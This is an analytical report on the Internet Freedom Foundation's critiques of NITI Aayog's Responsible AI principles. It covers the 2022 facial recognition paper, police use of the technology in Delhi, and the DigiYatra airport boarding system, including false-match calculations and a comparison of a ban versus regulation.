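# The Internet Freedom Foundation on NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers and facial recognition

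## The Responsible AI principles and IFF's first objections, 2018 to 2021

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian government's policy think tank. The government created it in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and the Prime Minister chairs it. It advises ministries and states but cannot make binding rules, which must come from Parliament, a regulator or a ministry acting under a statute. In 2018 it published a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), and from 2020 it worked on a series of papers called "Responsible AI for All". Two papers from 2021 set out seven ethical principles and ways to put them into practice. A third, a draft from November 2022, applied the principles to facial recognition, with the airport system DigiYatra as the case study.

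The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is a digital rights advocacy organisation in New Delhi. In 2020 it started Project Panoptic, which monitors the adoption of facial recognition in India, according to NRI Affairs' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question*. IFF also commented on NITI Aayog's papers as they came out. Throughout those comments, it disagreed with NITI Aayog about whether ethical principles from a purely advisory body protect anyone against a government or company that ignores them.

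### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system works in three steps. Software first locates a face in a photograph or video frame (detection). A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers (feature extraction). The network is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for two different people. Finally, the system scores how close the new list is to a stored one and reports a match if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen (comparison).

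The threshold affects two kinds of error. The system can declare two different people to be the same, which is a false match, or reject the right person, which is a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

How much this matters depends on the number of comparisons. In one-to-one verification, the system checks a face against a single claimed identity, as at an airport gate or on a phone. In one-to-many identification, it searches a whole database for a match, as police do with a picture of a suspect. Suppose each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. An impostor at the gate has that chance of getting through. A search of 100,000 strangers' faces has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match, if the errors are independent.

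Live facial recognition, which runs one-to-many searches on camera feeds in real time, multiplies the comparisons again. If 50,000 people walk past cameras linked to a watch list of 1,000 names, the system makes 50 million comparisons and, at the same error rate, raises about 500 false alerts. If ten people in the crowd are on the list and the system catches all ten, roughly 98% of its alerts are still wrong. These figures are illustrative; real error rates vary with the software, the lighting and the group a person belongs to. Indian police already use live facial recognition. NRI Affairs reports that at the AI summit India hosted in 2026, cameras compared live video with police databases that included repeat protesters, and more than 20,000 personnel relied on the system.

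In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Under the Puttaswamy test, a state intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Police therefore need a law that authorises them, whether they search a database for one murder suspect or scan everyone at a demonstration. They may plead a legitimate aim in both cases, but they will find proportionality much harder to show for the demonstration.

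### From the national strategy to the seven principles

The national strategy of June 2018 was mostly about growth. The Finance Minister had asked for it in that year's budget speech, and NITI Aayog picked health, education, agriculture, smart cities and mobility as the sectors where government should lead. The strategy made four groups of recommendations, covering research, skills, adoption and guidelines for "responsible AI". It also proposed an oversight body, an idea revived two years later.

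NITI Aayog then developed the principles with support from the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (World Economic Forum, 2020). A first version, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), was a set of slides for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020, with comments open until 20 August. In its legal summary, NITI Aayog held that existing legislation covered most of the harms it had studied and needed only to adapt, but on a later slide it conceded "gaps in legal protections" in India. Consumer law, for example, provided for accountability in general, but nobody had worked out whom to hold accountable when an AI system caused the harm.

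The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, responded to this draft with *Comments on the Working Document*, in which Mohandas, Basu and Tandon welcomed the draft as an acknowledgement that responsible AI must meet constitutional responsibilities. IFF's first known comments are on the next draft.

The final version of the principles came out in February 2021 as NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2021), part 1. The seven principles had the same names as in July:

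1. **Safety and reliability.** AI should work as intended, with monitoring through its life, and people who suffer unexpected harm should have access to grievance redressal, care and compensation.
2. **Equality.** AI must treat people alike when their relevant circumstances are alike.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, or deepen divisions of religion, race, caste, sex, descent or place of birth.
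4. **Privacy and security.** AI should keep the data used to train it private and secure, and only authorised people should have access.
5. **Transparency.** Developers should record how a system works and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible".
6. **Accountability.** Everyone who designs, builds or deploys a system must answer for their actions, assess its impact and provide for grievances.
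7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values.** AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

NITI Aayog derived the principles from the Constitution, citing the rights to equality (Article 14), against discrimination (Articles 15 and 16) and to life and privacy (Article 21). It cited the right to privacy without the three-part test that the state must meet to infringe it. The wording of the fourth principle leaves a related gap, because it protects data used for training but does not cover the search itself. A person whom a police camera picks out of a crowd has a complaint about that search, regardless of whose faces were used to train the software.

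That omission is odd, because NITI Aayog had considered surveillance. It discussed Clearview AI, an American company that collected more than three billion images from social media and sold face searches to police. It also warned that a wrong decision by a criminal identification system could deprive a person of fundamental rights. It suggested a process for raising objections and having a human step in before consequential decisions.

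### Enforcement by advice

Between those two versions of the principles, on 18 November 2020, NITI Aayog released a second set of slides, on how to enforce them. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020) on enforcement proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, with members from computer science, law, the social sciences, industry and civil society. The council would have seven functions:

- update the principles
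- sponsor research
- clarify what counts as responsible behaviour
- widen access to tools
- raise awareness
- coordinate regulators
- represent India abroad

It would advise and leave enforcement to existing regulators. NITI Aayog gave examples of such regulators in health and finance but named none for the police.

Public bodies buying AI would face firmer oversight from an ethics committee, which could review each purchase, weigh the potential for harm, recommend whether to approve the system, and ensure people had an affordable way to challenge its decisions. NITI Aayog wanted each committee to include a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and a representative of the people affected, and to document every review. For private firms, it thought voluntary self-regulation "may be a good starting point". High-risk uses, those that could significantly harm individuals, might be subject to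 mandatory requirements. Firms would show they had met these through a self-declaration or an independent audit.

NITI Aayog gave several reasons for this light touch. It argued that risk depends on use, giving the example of facial recognition, which carries different risks when it unlocks a phone than when it is used for surveillance. In the February paper, it added that regulation had historically lagged behind technology and that the risks of AI were too poorly understood for durable rules. India also trailed in private investment in AI, and compliance costs could keep start-ups out. The phone example is a good argument against a single rule for all facial recognition, but a poor one for leaving surveillance without a rule, since the comparison only works if one already knows which use is dangerous.

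Industry supported the approach but wanted it to be even lighter. BSA (2021), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, supported an advisory council and rules proportionate to risk. It argued that prescriptive requirements could backfire in a young field, and it asked NITI Aayog to delete the references to "enforcement mechanisms" because they suggested a regulator. It also wanted procurement guidelines to cover only high-risk uses, and it wanted India to adopt international standards instead of writing its own.

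NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, was cautious about the council. Its *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020) invited members to consider whether such a body was necessary yet and how effective it could be. In its formal feedback of 15 December 2020, NASSCOM recommended a five-level, risk-based model from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. It also pointed out that India would need a market of qualified auditors before high-risk systems could face independent audits, a practical issue the draft had not addressed. The German model's top level provided for a complete or partial ban on systems with an untenable potential for harm.

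### IFF's four heads, and what counts as a safeguard

IFF also sent comments on the enforcement draft. Its public summary, *Going beyond hashtags*, listed four issues, which IFF repeated as a numbered list in *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users*. The summary gives no arguments for these issues, so readers have to consult the draft to see what was at stake in each.

IFF's first point was the need for concrete overarching principles. At the time, the seven principles appeared only in the July slides, which named them without defining them, yet the November draft was already about enforcing them. The second point was the extent of the oversight body's role. The council's seven functions included no power to investigate a complaint, order a system switched off or impose a penalty. The third was robust regulation for the private sector, where NITI Aayog had proposed to start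 with voluntary measures. The fourth was restrictions on certain uses of AI, based on risk assessment. NITI Aayog had suggested extra requirements for high-risk systems but had not ruled out any use.

SFLC.in, a legal organisation that works on digital rights, objected that the first deadline for comments, 15 December 2020, gave the public less than the 30 days required by the government's own consultation policy. NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 15 January. More fundamentally, SFLC.in's *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* argued that the mechanism would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" because no law on AI backed it, and that the draft did not make clear what remedies a citizen harmed by an AI system would have.

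That objection gives a standard for judging the whole dispute. An enforceable safeguard needs a legal duty, a body able to act on a breach, and a remedy for the person harmed. If a police camera wrongly matches a man at a protest to a watch list and any of the three is missing, he depends on the goodwill of the police. The duty might be a statute that forbids officers to detain anyone on a match alone. The body might be an authority that can inspect the watch list and order deletions from it. The remedy might be clearing his name and compensating him.

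The Puttaswamy test comes closer to this standard than the seven principles do. It binds the state, and the High Courts and the Supreme Court can hear a petition and grant relief. In practice, though, the man has to learn that a camera flagged him and then find the means to go to court. The principles could have addressed this with a duty to notify him or a cheap complaints body. In the February text, NITI Aayog did ask for affordable redress, but it left this to those who design, build or deploy a system, in this case the police and their vendor, and set no consequence for failing to provide it.

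### The August 2021 paper

NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2021), part 2, settled the enforcement question in August. Its title replaced "enforcement" with "operationalizing" the principles, though "enforcement" still appears in the text. BSA had asked for something similar, but that alone doesn't prove that its letter caused the change. The companies also had other ways to give input. NITI Aayog thanked Google and Microsoft for their contributions to both final papers, along with academics and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank. Neither IFF nor SFLC.in appears in the acknowledgements.

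The final paper changed very little from the draft on IFF's second and fourth points. NITI Aayog kept the sliding scale, with stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm. Low-risk uses would be left to self-regulation, and regulators would supervise trials of uses whose risk was uncertain. Where a system could violate fundamental rights, the government "should consider increased scrutiny and mandate responsible AI practices". The council remained advisory, and NITI Aayog worried that the council might become a layer of "unnecessary supervision". The paper described the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which would ban a limited set of AI uses, but NITI Aayog recommended no bans.

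It was weaker than the draft in two places. The draft had made ethics committees for public purchases accountable for adherence to the principles. NITI Aayog reduced these to an expert advisory arrangement that "may be formulated", and warned against adding regulatory layers. It also dropped the passages on grievance redressal and compensation from the table that restates the seven principles, although it still mentioned redress elsewhere as a support for self-regulation.

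The paper's firmest proposal was to make responsible AI practices mandatory in government procurement. This could cover police purchases of facial recognition from private vendors. But a condition in a purchase contract binds the vendor to the department, which can choose not to enforce it, and the people whose faces are scanned are not parties to the contract.

NITI Aayog acknowledged that the law on electronic evidence did not cover the growing use of biometrics or of algorithms in predictive policing, and that these uses might require amendments or "bespoke legislation". It left the timing to "a relevant stage" and proposed no bill.

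## The 2022 facial recognition paper and IFF's response

In November 2022 NITI Aayog tried out its seven principles on facial recognition, which Indian police already used. *Responsible AI for All* (2022) was a draft discussion paper, with comments due by 30 November. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had contributed to the 2021 papers, helped write it, and several ministries gave input, including the Ministry of Home Affairs, which controls the Delhi Police. Much of the draft is about DigiYatra, but it also covers facial recognition in general and ends with recommendations for future government systems. NITI Aayog funded a later version, Vidhi's *Responsible AI* (2024), but did not vouch for its data.

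### What NITI Aayog proposed

NITI Aayog divided facial recognition into non-security and security uses. Non-security uses, such as unlocking a phone or boarding a plane, mostly rely on one-to-one verification of people who have agreed to it. Security uses, such as investigating crimes, tracing missing people and monitoring crowds, mostly rely on one-to-many identification. NITI Aayog considered the security uses riskier because the people in the database have usually not consented and a misidentification could lead to "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty".

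In the paper's introduction, NITI Aayog also set a general rule that use of facial recognition technology (FRT) should be voluntary and that "at no time should FRT become mandatory". Taken literally, this rule would exclude most police use of the technology, because police cannot ask everyone in a crowd for consent. NITI Aayog neither drew that conclusion nor wrote a different rule for the police.

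It sorted the risks into two groups. Design-based risks come from how people build and run a system:

- bad lighting, ageing or masks
- training data with too few faces from some groups
- untrained operators
- deliberately altered images
- data breaches
- confusion over which of the many firms and agencies involved is responsible
- secrecy

As evidence of bias, it cited an audit of four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls, in which the average error rate was 0.5% for men and 3% for women.

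Rights-based risks concern privacy, anonymity and control over one's own data. They can affect even people who never joined a scheme. In NITI Aayog's example, a man gives his photograph for a national identity card, and the government passes the card photographs to a second agency for face searches. If the software then mistakes a stranger for him, the man may be monitored or arrested, even if the stranger consented to the scan.

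The recommendations differ a good deal in what it would take to carry them out.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Does it need legislation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection law with a regulator, penalties and remedies, covering the police as well as companies | Parliament | Yes |
| Compliance with the Puttaswamy test for every government system | Legislatures, then each agency | Yes, where no law yet authorises the use |
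| Rules on bias, transparency and accountability | Left open: codes, self-regulation or statute | Yes, if they are to bind anyone who objects |
| Ethics committee to set acceptable error rates and report annually | The agency using the system | No, but the agency could then ignore it |
| Risk assessment before a tender, and published error rates for different groups | The agency buying the system | No |
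| Explainable software, outside audits and human review | Vendors, under contract | No |
| Complaints system with an ombudsman | The agency using the system | Yes, if the ombudsman is to have power over the police |

The government could have adopted about half of the list without Parliament, but mostly as promises by agencies about their own conduct.

In the draft, NITI Aayog listed unclear liability as a risk. It came closest to a recommendation when it asked the ethics committee for a document on accountability and "possible remedies". The press made the draft sound firmer than it was. Kumar, in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*, reported that it proposed imposing liability for harm.

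### Police use and the data protection bill

IFF's first reaction, *Brief explainer on Niti Aayog's discussion paper on facial recognition technology*, was fairly warm. It called the decision to address the technology specifically "commendable", but disputed any suggestion that only live facial recognition is worrying. IFF's formal response of 28 November, written with Anupam Guha, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Bombay, was much more critical. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at IFF, published a summary of it.

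IFF mainly objected that NITI Aayog had barely assessed police use. In *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, Jain counted at least 29 projects run by state and city police forces, besides a national system that the National Crime Records Bureau was developing. The objection is a little unfair, since the paper's chapters on risk discuss security uses at some length and an annex lists several police systems. But it is a fair criticism of the recommendations, none of which specifies when police may run a search, whom they may put on a watch list or what they must check before an arrest.

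NITI Aayog relied on a future data protection law, but IFF doubted it would help. The draft paper called for "rigorous standards" for biometric data without saying what they were. The government published its Digital Personal Data Protection Bill for comment in the same month, and IFF found no such standards in it. Clause 18 of the bill would have let the Union government exempt agencies of its choice for reasons that included state security and public order, which cover much of police work.

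Jain credited NITI Aayog with opposing exemptions for state agencies. NITI Aayog's wording was slightly weaker. It said the law must "adequately codify" privacy protections against state agencies, "including law enforcement", and it accepted "obvious exemptions" from its transparency rule for urgent surveillance. It still asked for more than the government's bill offered.

Even a law without exemptions would not have satisfied IFF, which called the institutions of Indian policing "inherently flawed" and the harm from any violation irreversible. The case for a ban depends on this premise, because better limits achieve little if the police will ignore them. Jain's summary gives no examples, but IFF already had some from Delhi.

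### What the Delhi Police disclosed

In *Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi*, the Delhi High Court allowed the city's police to obtain facial recognition to trace missing children. IFF asked about the system in January 2020 through a request for government records under the Right to Information Act, 2005. According to IFF's *Delhi Police*, the police cited that case as their legal basis but gave police investigation as the purpose. Tripathi and Jain write in *Explained* that the police used facial recognition after the 2020 riots in northeast Delhi, the 2021 violence at the Red Fort and the 2022 riots in Jahangirpuri.

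This is function creep, the spread of a system or its data beyond the use that justified it. Investigating a riot is a legitimate aim, so the police could probably meet that part of the Puttaswamy test. The legal basis is much weaker, because a court order about missing children is not a statute permitting searches of protest footage.

IFF sent three more requests under the Right to Information Act in October 2020 and February 2021. The police refused to answer most of the questions, citing "section 8(d)" of the Act, which does not exist. Section 8(1)(d) does exist, and protects trade secrets. In the Central Information Commission's *Anushka Jain vs Delhi Police* (2022), the Chief Information Commissioner found "no application of mind" in the refusals, ordered new replies within weeks and threatened penalties. Unlike NITI Aayog's principles, the Act placed a duty on the police and had a body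 that could enforce it with binding orders. IFF waited more than 20 months for the order on its two requests from October 2020.

In the replies, dated 25 July 2022, the police said they treated a match above 80% similarity as positive. They called anything lower a "false positive" but still checked it against other evidence. They compared faces with photographs collected under the Identification of Prisoners Act, 1920. Parliament had just replaced that law with one that, as Tripathi and Jain point out, lets police collect more kinds of data from more people. The Indian Express (2022) reported that the police also admitted they had never assessed the effect on privacy, and that they would not say whether the technology had led to arrests. Outlook India's *Explained* reported that police used matches above 80% to arrest alleged rioters, but the replies describe further investigation before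 any legal action.

The 80% is a similarity score, as Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022) explains in a correction, though some newspapers mistook it for an accuracy rate. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the police have the right person. Vendors also use different scales, so the same number can be strict on one product and lax on another. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's software at 80%, and it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with mugshots. That result is a reason to worry about Delhi's threshold, but it doesn't show how often the Delhi police's system makes false matches. The police would have to publish that rate, measured at 80% on their own images.

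The Delhi Police's treatment of lower scores is harder to defend. NITI Aayog suggested that software could return no result below a set confidence level, but the police kept weak matches as possible leads. Tripathi and Jain warned that this could draw a suspect's relatives, or people from communities the police already target, into investigations.

IFF's idea of function creep was also broader than NITI Aayog's "purpose creep", in which an agency reuses face data without consent. Jain added that facial recognition can spread into new places until people stop asking whether it belongs there. A rule against reusing data would not prevent this, because a city can install a new system and collect new data. Someone would have to decide before each installation whether that use is acceptable.

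### Explainability and error

NITI Aayog wanted developers to build systems that show which parts of a face contributed to a match. Jain replied that when a police officer arrests an innocent person, it makes no difference whether the software focused on the nose or the ears. IFF also said that practically nobody had deployed explainable deep learning. NASSCOM (2023), which represents India's technology industry, partly agreed, saying that full explainability "may not always be feasible" and suggesting human review, audits or limits on use as alternatives.

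IFF is right that an explanation does not prevent the arrest, but it could matter in court, and NITI Aayog was thinking of an auditor or a judge. The Pulitzer Center describes a prosecution over the Delhi riots in which a lawyer disputed a facial recognition match between security footage and a private video. The lawyer said the man in the video stood far back, in profile, and wore different clothes. A map of the matching features might help in such a case, though the defence would first need the score, the threshold and the list of other candidates. NITI Aayog did not recommend requiring their disclosure.

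IFF argued on technical grounds that facial recognition is "stochastic" and "brittle", so its errors are random and nobody can eliminate them. "Stochastic" is a loose description, because although training involves chance, a trained system usually gives the same score each time it compares the same two images. Its errors therefore often recur, which may be worse for the person affected. A man who closely resembles someone on a watch list could trigger an alert every time he passes the camera.

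The conclusion that errors will remain is correct, but for a different reason. The software gives some pairs of strangers higher similarity scores than some pairs of photos of the same person, so no threshold can perfectly separate matches from non-matches.

A "brittle" system fails badly on images unlike those in its training data. This does happen, but Jain overstated the problem by claiming that systems will always break down on "new" faces. Developers train systems to compare faces that were not in the training data, and many systems do this well.

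Test results also contradict IFF's claim that accuracy outside the laboratory is "extremely low", at least for good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of this software, and Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* quotes one on 12 million mugshots. The best system missed 0.12% of the people it should have found, at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced a top performance in the latest one-to-many round. The 2% accuracy that the Delhi Police reported to the High Court for their own system in 2018 is a poor guide to the current technology.

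Delhi's cameras may also fall well short of the mugshot results. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that missed matches depend strongly on image quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how American police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. In 2019 NIST also found that some algorithms produced more false positives for certain groups in one-to-many searches, but that the fairest algorithms were among the most accurate. A buyer can therefore avoid some of the bias by choosing well, as NITI Aayog's procurement advice assumed.

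Better software alone does not solve the problem of false matches in crowds, because their number also depends on the length of the watch list. NIST approximates the chance of a false match in one search as the number of faces in the database multiplied by the false match rate for a single comparison. The following figures are assumptions, not measurements from any Indian system.

In the earlier example, 50,000 people walk past cameras linked to a list of 1,000 names, and ten people on the list are in the crowd. If the false match rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, each passer-by has about a 0.1% chance of a false match. The system then raises about 50 false alerts instead of 500, and at most ten correct ones, so about five alerts in six are wrong. One in a million is the default rate in NIST's one-to-one test, where a mid-ranking product missed about 1.1% of true matches on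 border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

If the police extend the list to 100,000 names and leave the threshold unchanged, each passer-by has about a 9.5% chance of a false match, and the system wrongly flags around 4,800 people. If the list stays at 1,000 names but the false match rate is ten times higher for a fifth of the crowd, about 100 of the 140 false alerts involve people in that group.

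The police could raise the threshold to bring these numbers down. The best products would then miss few extra matches in clear, front-facing pictures, as the mugshot results show, but with blurred faces from a street camera, the system would miss many more of the people the police are looking for. An officer would therefore have a reason to keep the threshold low, while the harm would fall on the people wrongly flagged.

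### A ban, a moratorium or regulation

IFF made six recommendations for the final paper:

1. Set out the harms of police use and recommend a blanket ban on it.
2. Do the same for emotion recognition.
3. Create a framework for judging each use in public spaces, and say which uses by state bodies should be allowed.
4. Revise the advice on explainable systems.
5. Add explicit provisions against function creep.
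6. Revise the advice on data protection in light of the 2022 bill.

The third recommendation leaves room for some government uses, which affects how to read the other five. IFF was asking for a ban on police use of facial recognition, not on the technology as a whole.

NITI Aayog did not discuss emotion recognition, which is software marketed as able to infer feelings from a face. Jain argued that facial expressions have no simple relationship to emotions, especially across cultures, and that the spread of facial recognition supplies the pictures vendors use to train such software. More accurate face matching would not make emotion recognition reliable, since a system can identify someone perfectly and still have no sound way of telling what they feel.

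A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi agreed, and wanted to prohibit all such "junk science", including attempts to predict criminality from a face. *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022) went further than IFF on facial recognition itself, proposing a moratorium on every use until a statute authorises it and a separate one on police use until systems are 100% accurate. The police moratorium amounts to a permanent ban, because no system will reach 100%.

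IFF also noticed a weakness in NITI Aayog's reliance on audits. An auditor normally checks one party's conduct on behalf of another, but NITI Aayog never made clear whether the audits would serve the public or the agency using the system, and had not settled who would pay for them. IFF's complaint that the draft made no provision for remedies is somewhat harsh, because NITI Aayog proposed an ombudsman and wanted the data protection law to include penalties and remedies, though it left the details to that law and to the ethics committees.

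Other respondents were more supportive. SFLC.in, which had criticised the 2020 enforcement draft for its lack of legal backing, welcomed the initiative and hoped for similar work on other kinds of AI. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body that NASSCOM set up, broadly supported the recommendations. It wanted independent supervision, legal authorisation, supervised trials, and different obligations for one-to-one and one-to-many systems. It also noted that NITI Aayog had not discussed the risks to children, although states used the technology to look for missing children. However, it proposed that guidelines set the accuracy thresholds, which would leave a wrongly matched person with the same difficulty as the principles do. NASSCOM wanted stricter requirements where a system could affect human rights, but it also wanted to allow inferred consent in some circumstances.

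The case for regulating police use of facial recognition rather than banning it starts from how varied that use is. Identifying a lost child, or a murder suspect whose face appears clearly on camera, is very different from scanning everyone at a rally. In the first kind of search, officers can check a few candidates against other evidence, and the alternative may be an eyewitness, who also makes mistakes. A blanket ban would prevent these searches too. A statute could instead limit searches to serious offences, require a judge's approval, forbid arrests on a match alone and give the defence the full results. NITI Aayog surveyed foreign laws and found that they typically restrict the purposes of facial recognition, require prior authorisation and add safeguards such as human review, but it did not turn these into rules for the Indian police.

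IFF could reply that the Delhi Police already had a limited purpose, finding missing children, and went beyond it. That is good evidence against trusting the police to limit themselves, but weaker evidence against a statute with penalties, which nobody had tried. For searches in individual investigations, the best-supported proposal therefore seems to be the JNU group's first moratorium, which would end when a statute authorises the use. The Puttaswamy test requires a law anyway, and a moratorium would give agencies that want the technology a reason to seek one. IFF's case for a ban is much stronger for live scanning of crowds, because most people the system flags may be innocent even when the software works well.

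## DigiYatra as the test case, 2022 to 2026

For its case study, NITI Aayog chose DigiYatra, a much milder use of facial recognition than either kind of police search. It lets airline passengers who have signed up show their faces instead of their documents at airport checks. The Ministry of Civil Aviation launched it in 2017, and the Digi Yatra Foundation, a not-for-profit company founded in 2019, runs it.

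NITI Aayog was also assessing a system it had helped to create. In 2021 the DigiYatra Foundation asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the platform, and NITI Aayog convened an expert committee and held a competition with Amazon Web Services and others. The draft still called DigiYatra a proposal, but the first gates opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi on 1 December 2022, the day after comments closed. In *We wrote to the Ministry of Civil Aviation*, Jain described IFF's letter asking the ministry to stop the scheme.

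### From enrolment to boarding

A passenger with the app goes through five steps:

1. **Enrolment.** The passenger proves their identity, usually with Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and takes a selfie. The app turns these into a credential and stores it, encrypted, on the phone.
2. **Sharing.** Before a flight, the passenger adds a boarding pass and sends the credential to the departure airport. A shared ledger (a blockchain) helps the airport confirm that the credential is genuine.
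3. **Terminal entry.** A camera at an electronic gate compares the passenger's face with the credential, and the gate opens if they match.
4. **Later checks.** The passenger shows their face again at the security area and the boarding gate.
5. **Deletion.** The airport deletes its copy after the flight.

Passengers can also register on the day of travel without the app. According to ICAO's *DigiYatra Overview*, a 2024 presentation, four airports had kiosks for this and 12 newer ones offered it at the entry gates. Staff at those gates could therefore enrol someone who had only come to enter the terminal.

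It is unclear how long airports keep the data. The ministry said in April 2023 that airports delete it within 24 hours of departure. In The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024), Disha Verma of IFF quoted a clause in the ministry's policy under which airports retain travel data, including the credential, for 30 days. The two periods may come from different versions of the policy.

Verma also pointed out that while the ministry gave an assurance that there is no central storage, the founder of Dataevolve, the start-up that built the system, said authentication takes place on Amazon's cloud. Both could be true, since a cloud server can process a face without keeping it. Even without central storage, the data leaves the phone, and each departure airport holds a copy for a time.

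### How NITI Aayog assessed it

NITI Aayog went through the seven principles one at a time, listing DigiYatra's existing protections and suggesting others. It did not score DigiYatra or say whether the system met the principles.

| Principle | Existing protection | Main advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and reliability | An international standard for face images | Name an agency to publish standards on errors and bias; collect passenger feedback |
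| Equality | Special handling for older and disabled passengers; manual checks if the technology fails | Stop letting the "head of the family" consent for other adults |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Competition entries tested on disguised faces; a manual alternative | Keep the manual route permanently; give notices in English and a local language |
| Privacy and security | Credential on the phone; deletion after 24 hours | Set a retention period for each type of data; define security exceptions |
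| Transparency | Audits by "independent teams" and government agencies | Say who the auditors are and allow non-governmental ones; state how likely errors are |
| Accountability | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agents | Add a grievance process with an appeal; monitor performance |
| Positive human values | None listed | Let people withdraw if new uses emerge; write rules for sharing data with agencies |

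NITI Aayog's advice on security mattered most. The policy let the system's operators change the deletion settings "based on security requirements on a need basis" and share passenger data with any security or government agency under whatever protocols applied at the time. NITI Aayog wanted an ethics committee to identify the exceptions and write them into the operating procedures, and all sharing with agencies to meet the Puttaswamy test. This would have narrowed the exceptions only in the written rules, because the committee would have had no legal power over a security agency.

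NITI Aayog treated enrolment as a voluntary agreement, subject to the 2011 rules on sensitive data held by companies. It added that if DigiYatra became mandatory "in any way", the Puttaswamy test would apply to the scheme itself. Verma thought the scheme already failed that test, because no statute authorised it and convenience could not justify an intrusion on privacy. Her argument is weaker if passengers freely agree, since they can avoid the intrusion by using another gate. The legal position therefore depends heavily on whether passengers have a real choice when they enter the terminal.

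### IFF's objections and the Bengaluru calculation

IFF could not check NITI Aayog's assessment against the version of the DigiYatra policy it cited, version 7.5 from March 2021, because Jain found no official source that had published it. IFF used version 5.2, from August 2018, instead. NITI Aayog had praised the project for disclosing its workings in the policy and told other government projects to do the same. That praise is hard to accept when the public could read only an older version.

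Jain found that version 5.2 allowed data to be shared with security and other agencies without consent, and NITI Aayog's own reading confirms that version 7.5 still allowed this. Jain also objected that India had no data protection law to govern the scheme, and that the exemptions in the 2022 bill could cover DigiYatra as well as the police. The claim that India had no such law overlooks the 2011 rules, but those rules bind companies and not the agencies that might receive the data.

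IFF's remaining objection was that DigiYatra would not save time. Jain imagined a passenger, late for a flight, whose face fails to match at the kiosk and then at each checkpoint. Bengaluru airport handled 94,330 travellers on 21 October 2022. If the system had wrongly rejected 2% of them, about 1,886 people would have failed the check.

The multiplication is right, but Jain assumed that every traveller uses DigiYatra and goes through one check. The 2% was also an assumption, chosen as a low figure. Neither the ministry nor the Foundation appears to have published a failure rate measured at the gates.

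The closest available figures come from the supplier and the operator. Dataevolve said its algorithm was right 99% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *India travel system boasts 99% accurate facial authentication*. The Tribune's *Digi Yatra scales to 19 million users, targets 80% adoption by 2028* gave an adoption rate of 30% in December 2025. The table applies both figures to the same day's traffic, taking adoption to mean the share of passengers who use the system.

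| Share using DigiYatra | Failure rate per check | Checks | Passengers with at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (IFF) | 2% | 1 | about 1,886 |
| 30% | 2% | 1 | about 566 |
| 30% | 1% | 1 | about 283 |
| 30% | 1% | 3 | about 840 |

The last row treats failures as independent. In practice, someone who no longer resembles their enrolment photo will probably fail repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each would fail more times. All four figures are probably too high, because an airport's daily total normally includes arriving passengers, who do not need to pass these gates, and international travellers, whom DigiYatra did not then serve.

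On convenience, the ministry replies that DigiYatra cuts the average entry check from 15 seconds to 5, as reported in Infrastructure Today's *Digi Yatra Crosses 100 Million Journeys, Expands Seamless Travel Across 38 Airports*. Suppose that is correct and 1% of entry checks fail. For every 100 users, 99 save ten seconds each, or 990 seconds in total. The one failure would have to add more than 16 minutes to cancel that out. At IFF's 2% failure rate, each failure would have to add about eight minutes. IFF's claim that failures would "contribute enormously" to delays therefore looks doubtful, provided staff can check documents quickly. Still, a passenger whose check fails could miss a flight, while the others gain only ten seconds each. IFF reasonably asked for an independent audit of efficiency, which would have settled the question.

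Manual checks have worked in at least two breakdowns. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What India's DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel* describes a strike by about 40 unpaid DigiYatra staff at Surat airport, which shut the gates and sent everyone through manual checks. At Mumbai, the gates did not open for identical twins, according to The Logical Indian's *Digi Yatra Glitch at Mumbai Airport*, and staff let them in after checking their documents. The Foundation replied that such cases are rare and that passengers can always use ordinary identification.

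The twins' case is odd for a one-to-one system, because a gate that compared each twin only with their own credential should have let both through. One possible explanation is that the gate also compares each face with those of other enrolled passengers. That would be a small one-to-many search, though among people who had signed up for DigiYatra.

### Consent at the gate

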